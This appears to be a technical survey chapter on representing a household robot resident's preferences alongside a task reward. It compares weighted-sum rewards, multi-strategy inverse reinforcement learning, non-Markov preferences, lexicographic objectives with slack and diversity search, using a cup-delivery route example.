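A direct question can distinguish a resident who does not care about the window from one who forgot about it while teaching, even though both may give equally varied demonstrations. But the explanation that comes with the question may prevent the robot from learning how much she cares. If the robot explains that she should consider only distance from the window, she should choose B over A and C over B, because the hall is farthest away. The robot then learns that w is positive, but not whether it is 0.1, 0.5 or 3, for which the right routes are A, B and C respectively. One participant was also unsure how much weight to give the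 named feature against the others. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, for the same reason. It would be better to establish first that distance matters, and then ask how much it matters without telling her to consider only distance.

### When to ask and when to act

Every question takes up some of the resident's attention. Suppose a wrong route counts as a loss of 1, a question counts as a loss of 0.1, and she always answers correctly. If the robot is 70% sure that she wants B, driving B has an expected loss of 0.3, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is 0.05, so it should drive. The threshold is 90%, where driving and asking have the same expected loss.

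Unreliable answers lower the certainty at which the robot should act without asking. If the resident's answer is right nine times out of ten, following it has an expected cost of 0.1, plus 0.1 for the question. At 70% certainty, this total of 0.2 is still better than the 0.3 for not asking, but the robot should now act without asking once it is more than 80% sure. If she is right only two times out of three, asking once at 70% certainty is pointless, because B remains 54% likely even if she says "A", and the robot would still drive B.

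What the robot is unsure about also matters. Suppose the remaining 30% consists of a 5% chance that she wants A and a 25% chance that she does not mind. Driving B then has an expected loss of only 0.05, so the robot should do so without disturbing her.

Bıyık and colleagues have a related rule for a longer series of questions. They subtract each question's cost from its information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking as soon as the result is negative for every question. This is optimal if the aim is information, but a resident cares about what the robot does as a result. Learning whether her w is 0.5 or 2 could yield a full bit, but in this flat the robot would take route B either way.

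It is uncertain how much effort answering a question takes. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with another group of 12 who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions saved mostly physical effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for moving the arm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

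The 95% rule applies to a single trip. If the robot will carry a cup to the desk 20 times and the resident never comments, a wrong guess carries a penalty of 20 instead of 1. The expected penalty at 95% certainty is then 1.0, so it is well worth asking one question at a penalty of 0.1. If the resident would correct the robot after the first wrong trip at no extra penalty, the expected penalty falls back to 0.05, and the robot can drive B and see whether she objects.

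## Representing the preference inside the reward function

Once a robot has inferred that the resident likes distance from the window, the simplest way to act on this is to add it to the reward. People who think that everything a person wants is one reward will find this natural, but a designer can also do it just because it is convenient. The robot then maximises

total reward = task reward + w × preference feature

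A preference feature is a number that measures how much of some property a solution has. In the cup example, the feature is distance from the window, and w is again the value the resident places on each unit of that distance.

| w | Route A | Route B | Route C | Robot takes | Task return given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 7.2 | A | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.0 | B | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 11.0 | B | 0.2 |
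| 3 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 | C | 3.0 |

The robot takes route B when w is between 0.2 and 2.8, the range found earlier. Below 0.2 it takes route A. Above 2.8 the preference overrides the task, and the robot takes route C, which is outside the near-optimal set. Nothing in the formula marks the point where this happens.

### What a weighted sum offers

The designer needs only one optimiser, because any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise the total. The weight also gives an explicit exchange rate. If the task reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per second, w = 0.5 means the resident would accept a five-second delay for each extra unit of distance. The robot can also apply a stored value of w to a new layout, as in the example of the friend's flat.

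A designer who worries that the preference will override the task can limit its weight, w. If a robot maximises the total, the task return it gives up is at most w times the amount of the feature it gains. Distance from the window varies by 2 units in the flat, so with w at 0.25 the loss can't exceed 0.5, the slack used so far. Route B still has the higher total at that weight, 10.05 against 10.0. But the limit depends on the layout. If some route in the flat led 10 units away from the window, the same guarantee would require a weight of at most 0.05, and the robot would go back to route A. The alternative is to fix the slack and use the preference only to choose among routes within it.

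The shape of the feature matters as much as the weight. Suppose route B had a task return of 8.4 instead of 9.8, and the resident still liked it best. B would score higher than A only if w were above 1.6, but C would score higher than B whenever w was above 1.4, so no weight would make the robot take B. The designer could solve this with a feature that stops growing after one unit of distance. B and C would then receive the same bonus, and the robot would take B for every w above 1.6.

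The designer must also decide whether the robot earns the bonus once per trip or continuously. With a bonus of 0.1 per unit of distance per second, a robot standing in the hall gains 0.2 and loses 0.1 every second, so it would earn the most reward by never delivering the cup.

### Preference features on a robot arm

*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted sum as the reward for a robot arm carrying tomatoes past an obstacle. The researchers chose four preference features from earlier research: height above the table, distance to the obstacle, the side on which the arm passes it, and speed. They set the weights by hand for the robot's own terms, which covered short paths, avoiding collisions and moving at a safe default speed. The robot learned the preference weights from coactive feedback, in which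 people guided the arm through a better trip.

Several of the features level off. The height feature follows an S-shaped curve, so a demonstration 75 cm above the table barely changes the weight more than one at 70 cm. Other terms also have more influence on the path near the ends of the curve.

In the first experiment, 14 people chose their own preferences and taught them to the robot in one scene. The robot then applied the learned weights to two more scenes with different start, goal or obstacle positions. Most participants were satisfied there without giving another demonstration, and on average they spent 16.5 seconds interacting with the robot. One person, who was strict about height, had to give feedback three times in the first scene. In the second experiment, the researchers prescribed three path preferences. The robot's paths differed from the participants' own by an average of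 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, compared with 23% to 39% for two prepared paths that each ignored one preference. Those prepared paths are a weak baseline, and the study included no other learning method.

These results suggest that weights transfer between layouts, at least for simple features and similar tasks. They give less support to using a single optimiser for both path and speed. When Avaei and colleagues optimised the two together, a reward for high speed led to longer paths, and a reward for being in a certain region made the arm slow down there. They therefore optimised the path first and then the speed.

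They also observed the preference overriding the task. A strong preference for staying close to the obstacle could produce a path that briefly collided with it. Raising the collision penalty helped only up to a point, because a large enough penalty also distorted the path preferences.

### Learning the task and the strategies together

So far the designer has known the task reward and the features. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, tried to learn both parts from demonstrations by people who do the same task in different ways. Their algorithm, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), assumes that every demonstrator puts the task first and does it nearly optimally. The reward for strategy i is

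Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ·Sᵢ

where R₀ is a task reward that all demonstrators share, Sᵢ is the reward for the strategy, and αᵢ is a weight that the designer sets. Neural networks compute R₀ and each Sᵢ from the state and action, so nobody has to specify features.

MSRD builds on an earlier algorithm, AIRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. For each action in each state, it calculates

Dᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + πᵢ)

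where πᵢ is the probability that the robot's current policy for strategy i would take that action. A value of Dᵢ near 1 means that the action looks like a demonstrator's, and a value near 0 means that it looks like the robot's. The algorithm adjusts the rewards to increase

Σᵢ [average of log Dᵢ over the demonstrations + average of log(1 − Dᵢ) over the robot's attempts − αᵢ × average size of Sᵢ]

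The first two terms favor distinguishing demonstrations from the policies' attempts. The algorithm then updates each policy to increase its own reward Rᵢ, which makes its attempts more like the demonstrations. It repeats both steps.

The last term, the regularisation, separates the task from the strategy. Suppose one person demonstrates route A and another demonstrates route B, and delivering the cup is worth 10 points. The algorithm could put those 10 points into both strategy rewards Sᵢ, or once into the shared reward R₀. The robot would behave the same way, but with αᵢ = 1 the first arrangement has a penalty of 10 for each strategy and the second has none. What all demonstrators have in common therefore tends to move into R₀, leaving only their differences in Sᵢ.

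The same mechanism can wrongly include a preference in the task reward. If every demonstrator likes to stay away from the window, nothing in MSRD keeps that preference out of the task reward. A new user who likes the window would then have to overcome the part of the task reward that reflects other people's taste.

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated tasks for which they knew the true reward. One was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning the pole left or right. The other was moving a one-legged body forward by hopping or crawling. Programs produced the demonstrations by maximising the task reward plus a bonus for being different.

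The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the one-legged body. AIRL, which learns a single reward from all the demonstrations, reached 0.51 and 0.89 because it mixed the task with the style of some demonstrators. The evidence on the strategy rewards is weaker. For the pole, the learned strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.779 with the true ones, compared with 0.635 when AIRL learned each strategy separately. This difference has a p-value of 0.043 in a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test would give 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

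A high correlation also doesn't show that the exchange rate is right, because rescaling a reward doesn't change the correlation. If the cup robot learned task returns of 5.0, 4.9 and 3.5 for the three routes, their correlation with the true returns would be 1. But the robot would choose the hall once w exceeded 1.4 instead of 2.8, so it would take the wrong route for a resident with w = 2.

In a test on a real robot, ten students guided its arm through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for the original demonstrations and 1.284 after the researchers altered the recordings so that the return failed, which suggests that the reward reflected the goal of the task. However, the researchers had told the students which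 stroke to demonstrate and gave the algorithm the labels. The strokes therefore did not express the students' preferences, though the experiment does show that a robot can learn several styles of one task from people.

### Demonstrations without strategy labels

A household robot would have to determine, without being told, whether a new user's way of doing a task matches one it has already learned. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) extends MSRD to demonstrations that arrive one at a time and without labels. Its algorithm, FLAIR, handles each new demonstration as follows.

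1. It looks for a mixture of the strategies it already has that reproduces the demonstration. A mixture is a weighted average of the actions that the known policies would take, and the algorithm tries random weights and keeps the best.
2. If the mixture's behaviour is close enough to the demonstration, FLAIR stores the weights and trains no new policy.
3. Otherwise it learns a new strategy from the demonstration and keeps it only if it matches the demonstration better than the mixture does.
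4. It updates the shared task reward and the strategy rewards.

Averaging actions works for some tasks and fails for others. Averaging a topspin and a slice produces something like a push, but averaging route A and route B sends the robot into the table. FLAIR evaluates a mixture by the trajectory it produces, so it should reject the mixture of routes and learn a new strategy.

The mixture weights also help keep the strategy rewards distinct. If a stroke is half topspin, FLAIR pushes the topspin reward to make that stroke half as probable as a pure topspin stroke. Under the Boltzmann model, its total topspin reward would then be lower by ln 2, or about 0.69. For a stroke that is one tenth topspin, the gap would be about 2.3. Without this rule, the strategy rewards in the pole task did not distinguish between the strategies.

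With ten demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks, FLAIR learned a task reward that correlated with the true one at 0.953 for the pole, 0.614 for landing a spacecraft and 0.582 for a two-legged walker. The last two correlations were higher than those of the alternatives, but the learned reward still accounted for only about a third of the variation in the true one. With 100 demonstrations for each of the same three tasks, FLAIR learned 17, 10 and 6 strategies. Five could in principle have covered all the demonstrations, because 95 of the 100 were mixtures of five basic policies.

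The table-tennis test is closer to a real preference than the MSRD test. One person first taught the robot four strokes, and 28 others then demonstrated the stroke they liked best. Each of the 28 watched the robot play in three ways and rated each one without knowing which was which.

| Policy | Task score | Score for matching the user's style |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Learned from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
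| Deliberately bad mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best mixture significantly beat both alternatives on both scores. This supports reusing known policies for a new user, but it does not test the reward decomposition, because the robot blended policies rather than maximising a sum of rewards. Chen and colleagues add that if the first few users are unrepresentative, they can bias the task reward for all later users.

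### Demonstrators who also make mistakes

MSRD and FLAIR learn from demonstrations, so they can't easily perform the task better than the demonstrators. *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020) distinguishes differences in strategy between demonstrators from differences in how well they perform. A household robot will encounter both kinds of difference at once. A demonstration of route C may come from someone who likes the hall or from someone who took a wrong turn.

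*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) addresses this with an algorithm called REPRESENT. For each demonstrator, the algorithm learns an initial reward and policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy, and fits a smooth curve to the resulting fall in performance. It uses the curve to estimate roughly how good each noisy trajectory is, without further human input. A reward that explains the decline can also extrapolate to behavior better than the demonstrator's. The algorithm then trains a shared task reward and separate strategy rewards to match the curves, using MSRD's penalty on large strategy rewards and FLAIR's rule for keeping strategies distinct.

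With poor demonstrations of two strategies, the learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.949, 0.929 and 0.999 in three simulated tasks. On the same data, MSRD's correlations were 0.551, 0.709 and −0.303, and the last varied enormously between runs. In 2020, MSRD had reached 0.943 with a one-legged body and near-optimal demonstrations. It therefore seems to depend heavily on demonstrations being near-optimal, although the two test sets differ.

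The next table gives the true task return of the demonstrations and of the policies learned with REPRESENT's rewards. People used a keyboard to provide the demonstrations for the kettle task, in which a simulated arm pushes a kettle by its body or handle. Programs generated the demonstrations for the other tasks.

| Simulated task | Demonstrations, strategies 1 and 2 | Learned, strategy 1 | Learned, strategy 2 | Learned, task reward only |
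|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged body | 1,198 and 1,588 | 1,316 | 2,893 | 1,692 |
| Running body | 1,243 and 1,173 | 3,930 | 3,861 | 3,540 |
| Two-part pendulum | 862 and 1,218 | 9,351 | 9,350 | 9,351 |
| Kettle | −123 and −174 | −122 | −169 | −106 |

The robot did better than its demonstrators in every row, but in the only task with human demonstrations, the improvement within each strategy was small. In the first two rows, the policy optimised only for the task did worse at it than the policy that also followed a preference. It should have done at least as well, so either the learned task reward was still inaccurate or the optimiser did not fully maximise it.

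Xue and colleagues compared the combined rewards for each strategy with the true task reward. This tests whether the preference harms task performance, but not whether the robot captured the preference. An experiment with the one-legged body suggests a trade-off between the two. Without the penalty on strategy rewards, the task-only policy improved from 1,692 to 1,785, but the two strategy policies fell to 1,090 and 2,269 and the strategies became less distinct. Adding a third strategy for the running body also lowered the first strategy's return from 3,930 to 2,279. The algorithm needs strategy labels, and Xue and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

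### Preferences that no reward can express

All these methods search for a reward that depends only on the current state and action, called a Markov reward. If no such reward fits the preference, better data and optimisers would not help. Abel and colleagues study whether one exists for three kinds of task.

- A set of acceptable policies divides policies into good and bad. "Take route A or B, never C" is an example.
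- A policy ordering ranks some or all policies, as in "B is better than A, and both are better than C."
- A trajectory ordering ranks particular runs of a fixed length. A run past the sofa without a spill might rank above one past the window without a spill, and both above any run with a spill.

A reward that expresses a set of acceptable policies must give each of them a higher return than any other policy, and their returns must be equal or differ by no more than the slack. A reward that expresses an ordering must produce returns that follow the ranking. A reward exists for each of the three examples, but Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no reward can express.

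In one such case, the robot passes two tables on its way to the desk, each on the left or the right. The resident wants it to pass both on the same side but does not care which. The four policies are LL, RR, LR and RL. At the second table, the robot's state includes its position but not the side on which it passed the first.

Let a_L and a_R be the reward for passing the first table on the left or right, and b_L and b_R the same for the second, with any discounting included. Then

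J(LL) = a_L + b_L

J(RR) = a_R + b_R

J(LR) = a_L + b_R

J(RL) = a_R + b_L

Both J(LL) + J(RR) and J(LR) + J(RL) equal a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, so

J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)

If both consistent policies scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. That is impossible, so no Markov reward can express the preference. Allowing slack does not help, because every acceptable policy must still score higher than every unacceptable one.

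The preference also breaks the last of Bowling and colleagues' five conditions, that adding the same first step to two continuations can't reverse their order. Here, the better continuation is the one that matches the side on which the robot passed the first table, so the first step can reverse the order.

A reward of 1 for each table passed on the left makes the robot always choose LL, which the resident would be happy with, but it encodes a preference for the left that she never had. If a box blocks the left side of the second table, LR earns 1 and RR earns 0, so a robot that knows about the box passes the first table on the left and the second on the right, even though the resident wants RR.

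Preferences of this kind concern patterns over time. Somebody might want the robot to vary its route so that it does not wear out one strip of carpet, or to keep moving in whatever direction it started. To estimate how often no reward can express a preference, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random sets are not human preferences, so the exact shares are weak evidence about households, but near-optimal sets often do contain very different solutions.

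Their results also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who knows every environment can calculate whether a shared reward exists, but that full list isn't available when a robot moves to an unfamiliar flat.

### Adding memory to the state

As with the robot that had to return by its outward route, the designer adds the relevant part of the past to the state, which here is the side on which the robot passed the first table. The reward function can then give 1 for passing the second table on the same side, so LL and RR earn 1 while LR and RL earn 0. When the box blocks the left side of the second table, the robot chooses RR.

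Remembering which side the robot chose enlarges the state space. Beyond the first table, every position now exists in two versions, and the robot has to learn what to do in each. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number again. A robot with 1,000 positions that remembered its side at each of ten tables would have up to 1,024,000 states. To pass all ten on the same side, it only needs to remember its side at the first, so a designer who knows which fact matters can avoid most of this growth.

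A reward machine can represent the preference compactly. It has a few memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward that depends on the move. If the robot should pass every table in a row on the same side, three states are enough: no table passed yet, first table passed on the left, and first table passed on the right. The robot loses a point each time it passes a later table on the other side.

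Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards and reward machines. They conclude that none both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current techniques. For instance, reward machines and temporal logic formulas can each express some objectives that the other cannot. They require a method to reproduce a complete ranking of policies, which is a demanding standard, since a resident may only need the robot to behave well. They defend it by arguing that training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the others affects what the robot learns.

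In principle, a reward function that can use memory of past steps can represent any preference that meets the first four conditions in Bowling and colleagues' paper. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of everything that has happened so far. But computing this reward may require a complete record of the past, which no real robot can keep indefinitely.

Learning such a reward from people is harder still. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward. Suppose the resident demonstrates LL half the time and RR the other half, and the robot treats these as one strategy. The demonstrations pass each table on the left and on the right equally often, so the robot infers that she does not care about the side. If it chooses a side at random at each table, it passes the tables on different sides on half of its trips,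 which is what she wanted to avoid.

Strategy labels can replace memory here. If someone labels the LL and RR demonstrations as two strategies, MSRD can learn one Markov reward for keeping left and another for keeping right. A robot that follows either reward for the whole trip will satisfy the resident, but neither reward determines which one to follow on a given trip.

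## Representing the preference as a choice within the near-optimal set

A robot can also keep the preference out of the reward and apply it after the task, in two steps.

1. It finds the near-optimal set.
2. From this set it takes the solution the person likes best.

If L(π) stands for how much the person likes solution π, the robot solves

maximise L(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J* − ε

With a slack of 0.5, only routes A and B pass the first step, so the robot never takes route C. It takes route B if the resident likes B even slightly more than A. A single reliable comparison can establish which of the two she prefers, whereas with a weighted sum the robot would also have to estimate whether her weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 2.8.

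The two-step rule can also produce solutions that no choice of weight produces. In the version of the flat where route B had a task return of 8.4, no weight on distance made the robot take B. Under the two-step rule with a slack of 2, the threshold is 8.0, which B passes and C does not, so the robot takes B.

### Ordered objectives with slack

The rule belongs to a family of methods with lexicographic objectives, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In a strict lexicographic order, the resident's preference would only break exact ties in task return. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relaxed this by allowing slack, a limited loss in a higher-priority objective, and also let the order of the objectives depend on the situation.

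Wray and colleagues' example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. The planner minimises travel time first and fatigue second while the driver is attentive, and reverses the order once the driver is tired. They allowed 10 seconds of slack in the expected travel time, so that the planner could choose a slightly slower route with more self-driving. On a map of central Boston, it planned a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer one along self-driving roads for a tired driver. The example shows that the method can express these preferences, but no drivers took part, so it doesn't show whether people would order their objectives this way.

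An order that changes with the situation can produce policies that no fixed weighting can. In a four-state example from the same paper, the desired actions in two states are both optimal only when the first objective has a weight of one third, while those in the other two states require a weight of two thirds.

*Lexicographic* methods extend to any number of objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with all policies and keeps those whose value on the first objective is within a given slack of the best. Among these, it keeps the policies within a second slack of the best value on the second objective, and so on. For the cup, the order might be task return, distance from the window and quietness. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) replaces the single sequence with a branching order, in which each link between two objectives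 has its own slack.

The robot can learn a lower-priority objective from people. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used several forms of feedback to teach agents a penalty for negative side effects. In three test domains, the agents then reduced those effects while keeping any loss on the assigned task within a set limit. A resident's comments about the window could supply a second objective in the same way.

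### Slack on the whole return or at each state

The near-optimal set limits the loss over the whole task. The planning algorithm of Wray and colleagues instead limits the loss at each state, so it can filter actions one state at a time. For each action, it calculates the return the robot would get by taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. It keeps every action whose return is within an allowance η of the best, then uses the next objective to choose among them.

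The allowance has to be small enough that the losses can't add up to more than ε. In the worst case, the robot loses η at every step. Discounting multiplies the loss at step t by γᵗ, so the total is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Setting this equal to ε gives

η = (1 − γ)·ε

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the allowance is 0.05. With γ = 0.99 it is only 0.005.

This rule excludes route B. Suppose the robot chooses its route at the kitchen door and the task returns already include discounting. Turning towards the sofa lowers the best achievable return from 10.0 to 9.8, a loss of 0.2, which is four times the allowance. Route B loses nothing after that, so its total loss is well within the slack of 0.5. The robot still takes route A, because under the per-state rule most of the slack is reserved for later losses, which never happen on route B.

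To admit B, the designer would have to raise the allowance to 0.2, which guarantees only that the total loss is at most 2. Allowing 0.5 at every state would permit a total loss of 5. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that slacks small enough to keep the guarantee are generally too tight for user preferences. Wray and colleagues suggest that designers can relax the bound in practice, but then the designer no longer knows how much task return the robot may lose.

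Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein revised the method later in 2015 by applying the slack to the whole return. Their procedure first finds the best task return J*. It then optimises the second objective while keeping the task return above J* − ε, and adds a similar constraint before optimising each further objective. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, cites Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein's finding that the per-state rule can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

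In 2022, Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack in simulation. In a rescue task with limited fuel, the per-state rule produced sudden jumps between fast and economical plans as the slack grew, while slack on the whole return traded time for fuel gradually. The differences were smaller on simulated racetracks. Slack on the whole return used to require a linear program over every state. Some of the larger rescue problems had about 89 million states, and the linear program solved none of these within an hour. Search methods that expanded only promising states generated roughly 3,000 to 10,000 states on average and solved between 17 and 28 of every 30 problems.

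Miura and colleagues show that when slack is allowed on the whole return, the best policy may have to choose at random, because J is an average over trips. If the robot tries to maximize its average distance from the window, it can take route B on 89.3% of trips and the hall on 10.7%, for an average return of 9.5 and an average distance of 1.107, compared with a distance of 1 for always taking B. The claim that the robot never takes route C therefore holds only if it has to commit to one route. Restricting the search to policies without random choices solves this in the flat, but in large problems finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

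An average can also be high despite rare failures. A robot that took route A on 19 trips out of 20, but never arrived and earned nothing on the other, would still average 9.5. The per-state rule is stricter because its guarantee holds from every state. Strict priority without slack also avoids the problem, since *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that a single policy can then be optimal from every starting state. However, strict priority excludes route B.

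### Searching a set that is too large to list

A robot in a real flat has far more than three candidate routes, so it can't list the near-optimal set and ask the resident to choose. It can look for a handful of good solutions that differ from one another. DOMiNO, the algorithm from 2022 that trains several policies at once, solves

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α·J* for every i

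*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* measures diversity with features of the robot's behaviour, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. Each policy has a list of average feature values, ψᵢ, and

Diversity = ½ Σᵢ (distance from ψᵢ to the nearest other ψⱼ)²

The algorithm uses this to derive an extra reward for each policy, which is high when the robot's current features differ from those of the most similar other policy. A multiplier weights the task reward against this diversity reward. It rises when the policy's return is below the threshold and falls when the return is above it, so the designer does not have to choose the multiplier.

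Suppose DOMiNO trains two policies for the cup, with distance from the window as the only feature and α at 0.9. The first policy maximises task return and takes route A. The diversity reward pushes the second policy away from the window. If it takes the hall, its return of 7.0 is below the threshold of 9.0, and the multiplier rises until the policy mostly takes route B. It may still take the hall occasionally, because this threshold also applies to average return.

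For a simulated two-legged body that had to stand, the ten policies' behaviors included standing on either leg, spreading the legs and stamping. The researchers also tried a fixed weight in place of the multiplier, but small changes in that weight shifted the results abruptly from diverse but poor policies to good but similar ones. SMERL, an earlier method that adds a diversity bonus only once a policy is good enough, could match some of DOMiNO's results after careful tuning. However, the setting that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity when the number of policies changed.

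A varied set is also useful when circumstances change. The researchers altered the body or its surroundings, for instance by repeatedly disabling two joints, then ran each of the ten policies ten times and kept the best. When the changes were large, the best policy earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only for the task.

In that test, the algorithm chose the winner by its reward. A resident could choose by taste instead, and finding her favourite of ten would take nine comparisons if her answers were reliable. However, the set contains what she wants only if the features capture it. If they record the robot's speed and joint positions but not where it is in the room, routes A and B have almost the same features, and the search may not find both.

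*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* points out that setting the threshold as a ratio of the best return assumes that the return is positive. If the robot receives only penalties and the best return is −10, a threshold of nine tenths is −9, which no policy can reach.

### Changing the reward to steer an agent into the set

Sometimes a designer can't build the two-step rule into a robot, perhaps because its learning algorithm accepts only a reward function. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied this situation in 2022. The designer has a set of admissible policies and changes the original reward R to a new reward R′. The aim is to

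minimise (size of the change from R to R′) − λ × (task return under R)

subject to the requirement that every policy within ε of the best under R′ is admissible. The number λ sets how much the designer cares about task return compared with keeping the change small. Here ε describes an agent that may stop learning anywhere within ε of the best.

Suppose only route B is admissible, each trip is a single decision and the agent's tolerance is 0.5. A bonus of 0.21 for route B makes it the best route, at 10.01, but the agent might still settle for A, at 10.0, unless B leads by 0.5. Banihashem and colleagues measure the change as the square root of the sum of squared adjustments, so the smallest sufficient change raises B by 0.35 to 10.15 and lowers A by 0.35 to 9.65. A designer using a weighted sum needs a similar margin whenever the optimiser is imperfect.

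Rare situations require much larger margins, because a mistake there hardly affects the average. If a choice comes up on one trip in 100, the right action must score 50 points higher than any alternative (0.5/0.01) before an agent with this tolerance is certain to take it.

Abel and colleagues found that no reward can express some sets of acceptable policies. Banihashem and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the agent adopt some policy in the set, and they prove that a solution always exists if the set contains at least one policy. By this standard, a reward for passing both tables on the left is good enough.

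The set can contain exponentially many policies, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal change to the reward is NP-hard. They therefore solve a simpler problem, in which the designer selects one admissible policy and makes the agent follow it. The result is always admissible, but it can remove a choice the resident should have had. If routes A and B are both admissible, the original reward already keeps the agent out of the hall and needs no change. Solving the simpler problem would still raise A to 10.15 and lower B to 9.65, so that the agent always takes A.

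### Objections to a fixed slack

One objection to the two-step rule is that it can sacrifice task return for almost no benefit. If the resident values each unit of distance at only 0.001, the robot still gives up 0.2 of task return to take route B. A designer who chose the slack because losses up to 0.5 make no practical difference can reply that nothing important is lost. But if the slack is the most task return the robot may give up for a preference, a loss of 0.2 is allowed but still matters. In that case, the designer can use the slack to exclude route C and then maximise the weighted sum among the remaining routes.

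| Value of each unit of distance | Weighted sum | Two-step rule | Weighted sum within the near-optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | B | A |
| 0.5 | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | B | B |

The combined rule gives a sensible answer in each row, but the robot again has to estimate the weight, or at least judge whether it exceeds 0.2.

The last row raises the opposite complaint. A resident who values distance at 3 points per unit would prefer route C, but the robot refuses to take it. It would also refuse a route with a return of 9.49, just below the threshold, however much she liked it. Whether this is a fault depends on who set the task. If her employer needs the cups delivered on time, the limit keeps her preferences from overriding that need. If she lives alone and set the task herself, she should be able to loosen the limit, since it protects nobody. The robot could at least tell her when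 a route she might like narrowly misses the threshold. Random choice would make the cutoff less strict, since the robot could take the 9.49 route on 98% of trips and route A on the rest, but few residents would understand why it sometimes took route A.

The designer also has to choose the slack. In the flat, the exact number hardly matters, because a robot that commits to one route will choose B with any slack from 0.2 to just under 3. The number can matter more when preferences are on a continuous scale. Suppose the resident likes the cup carried as high as possible, and each centimetre of height lowers the task return by 0.01. The robot will use all the slack it has, raising the cup by 50 cm with a slack of 0.5 and by 100 cm with a slack of 1, so the designer's number determines the height. If she instead has a favourite height 20 cm above the default, the robot will stop there with either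 slack.

Miura and colleagues argue that slack can still be easier to specify than the alternatives. If a designer demands a return of at least 10.5, no route in the flat can meet it, whereas a slack always leaves at least the best solution. People may also find it natural to state a tolerance relative to the best, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest trip. The 95% range in Tripathi's thesis cannot serve as such a tolerance because it measures only chance variation.

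A robot might learn part of the answer from choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) infers several reward functions and their priority order from observed preferences. If the resident takes route B when A is free, and she knows both routes, the robot also learns that she tolerates a loss of at least 0.2. It learns nothing about her upper limit until she turns down a route she would otherwise like.

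### When the task return is unknown

The two-step rule requires the robot to know the task return of each solution and the best return available, but a household robot may have only demonstrations, some of them clumsy. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions often satisfice, meaning they look for something acceptable instead of the best. For example, a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content even if the landing was slow and jerky.

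In this method, a person has one or more aspirations, each consisting of a cost measure and a threshold. A trajectory is acceptable if its cost on each measure is below the corresponding threshold. The robot never learns the thresholds. It assumes that each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, and tries to beat the demonstration on every feature that could count as a cost. If it succeeds, its trajectory must also be acceptable, whatever weights the person puts on those features.

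The method measures how far the robot is from this goal with a quantity called subdominance. For a robot trajectory ξ and a demonstration ξ̃,

subdominance = Σₖ max(0, αₖ·(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1)

where fₖ is the amount of cost feature k and αₖ sets the required margin. The sum is zero only if the robot beats the demonstration by at least 1/αₖ on every feature.

Suppose the resident demonstrates a 30-second trip that jolts the cup four times, and both values of αₖ are 0.5, so the margin is 2.

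| Robot's trip | Time term | Jolt term | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 seconds, 2 jolts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 seconds, 2 jolts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
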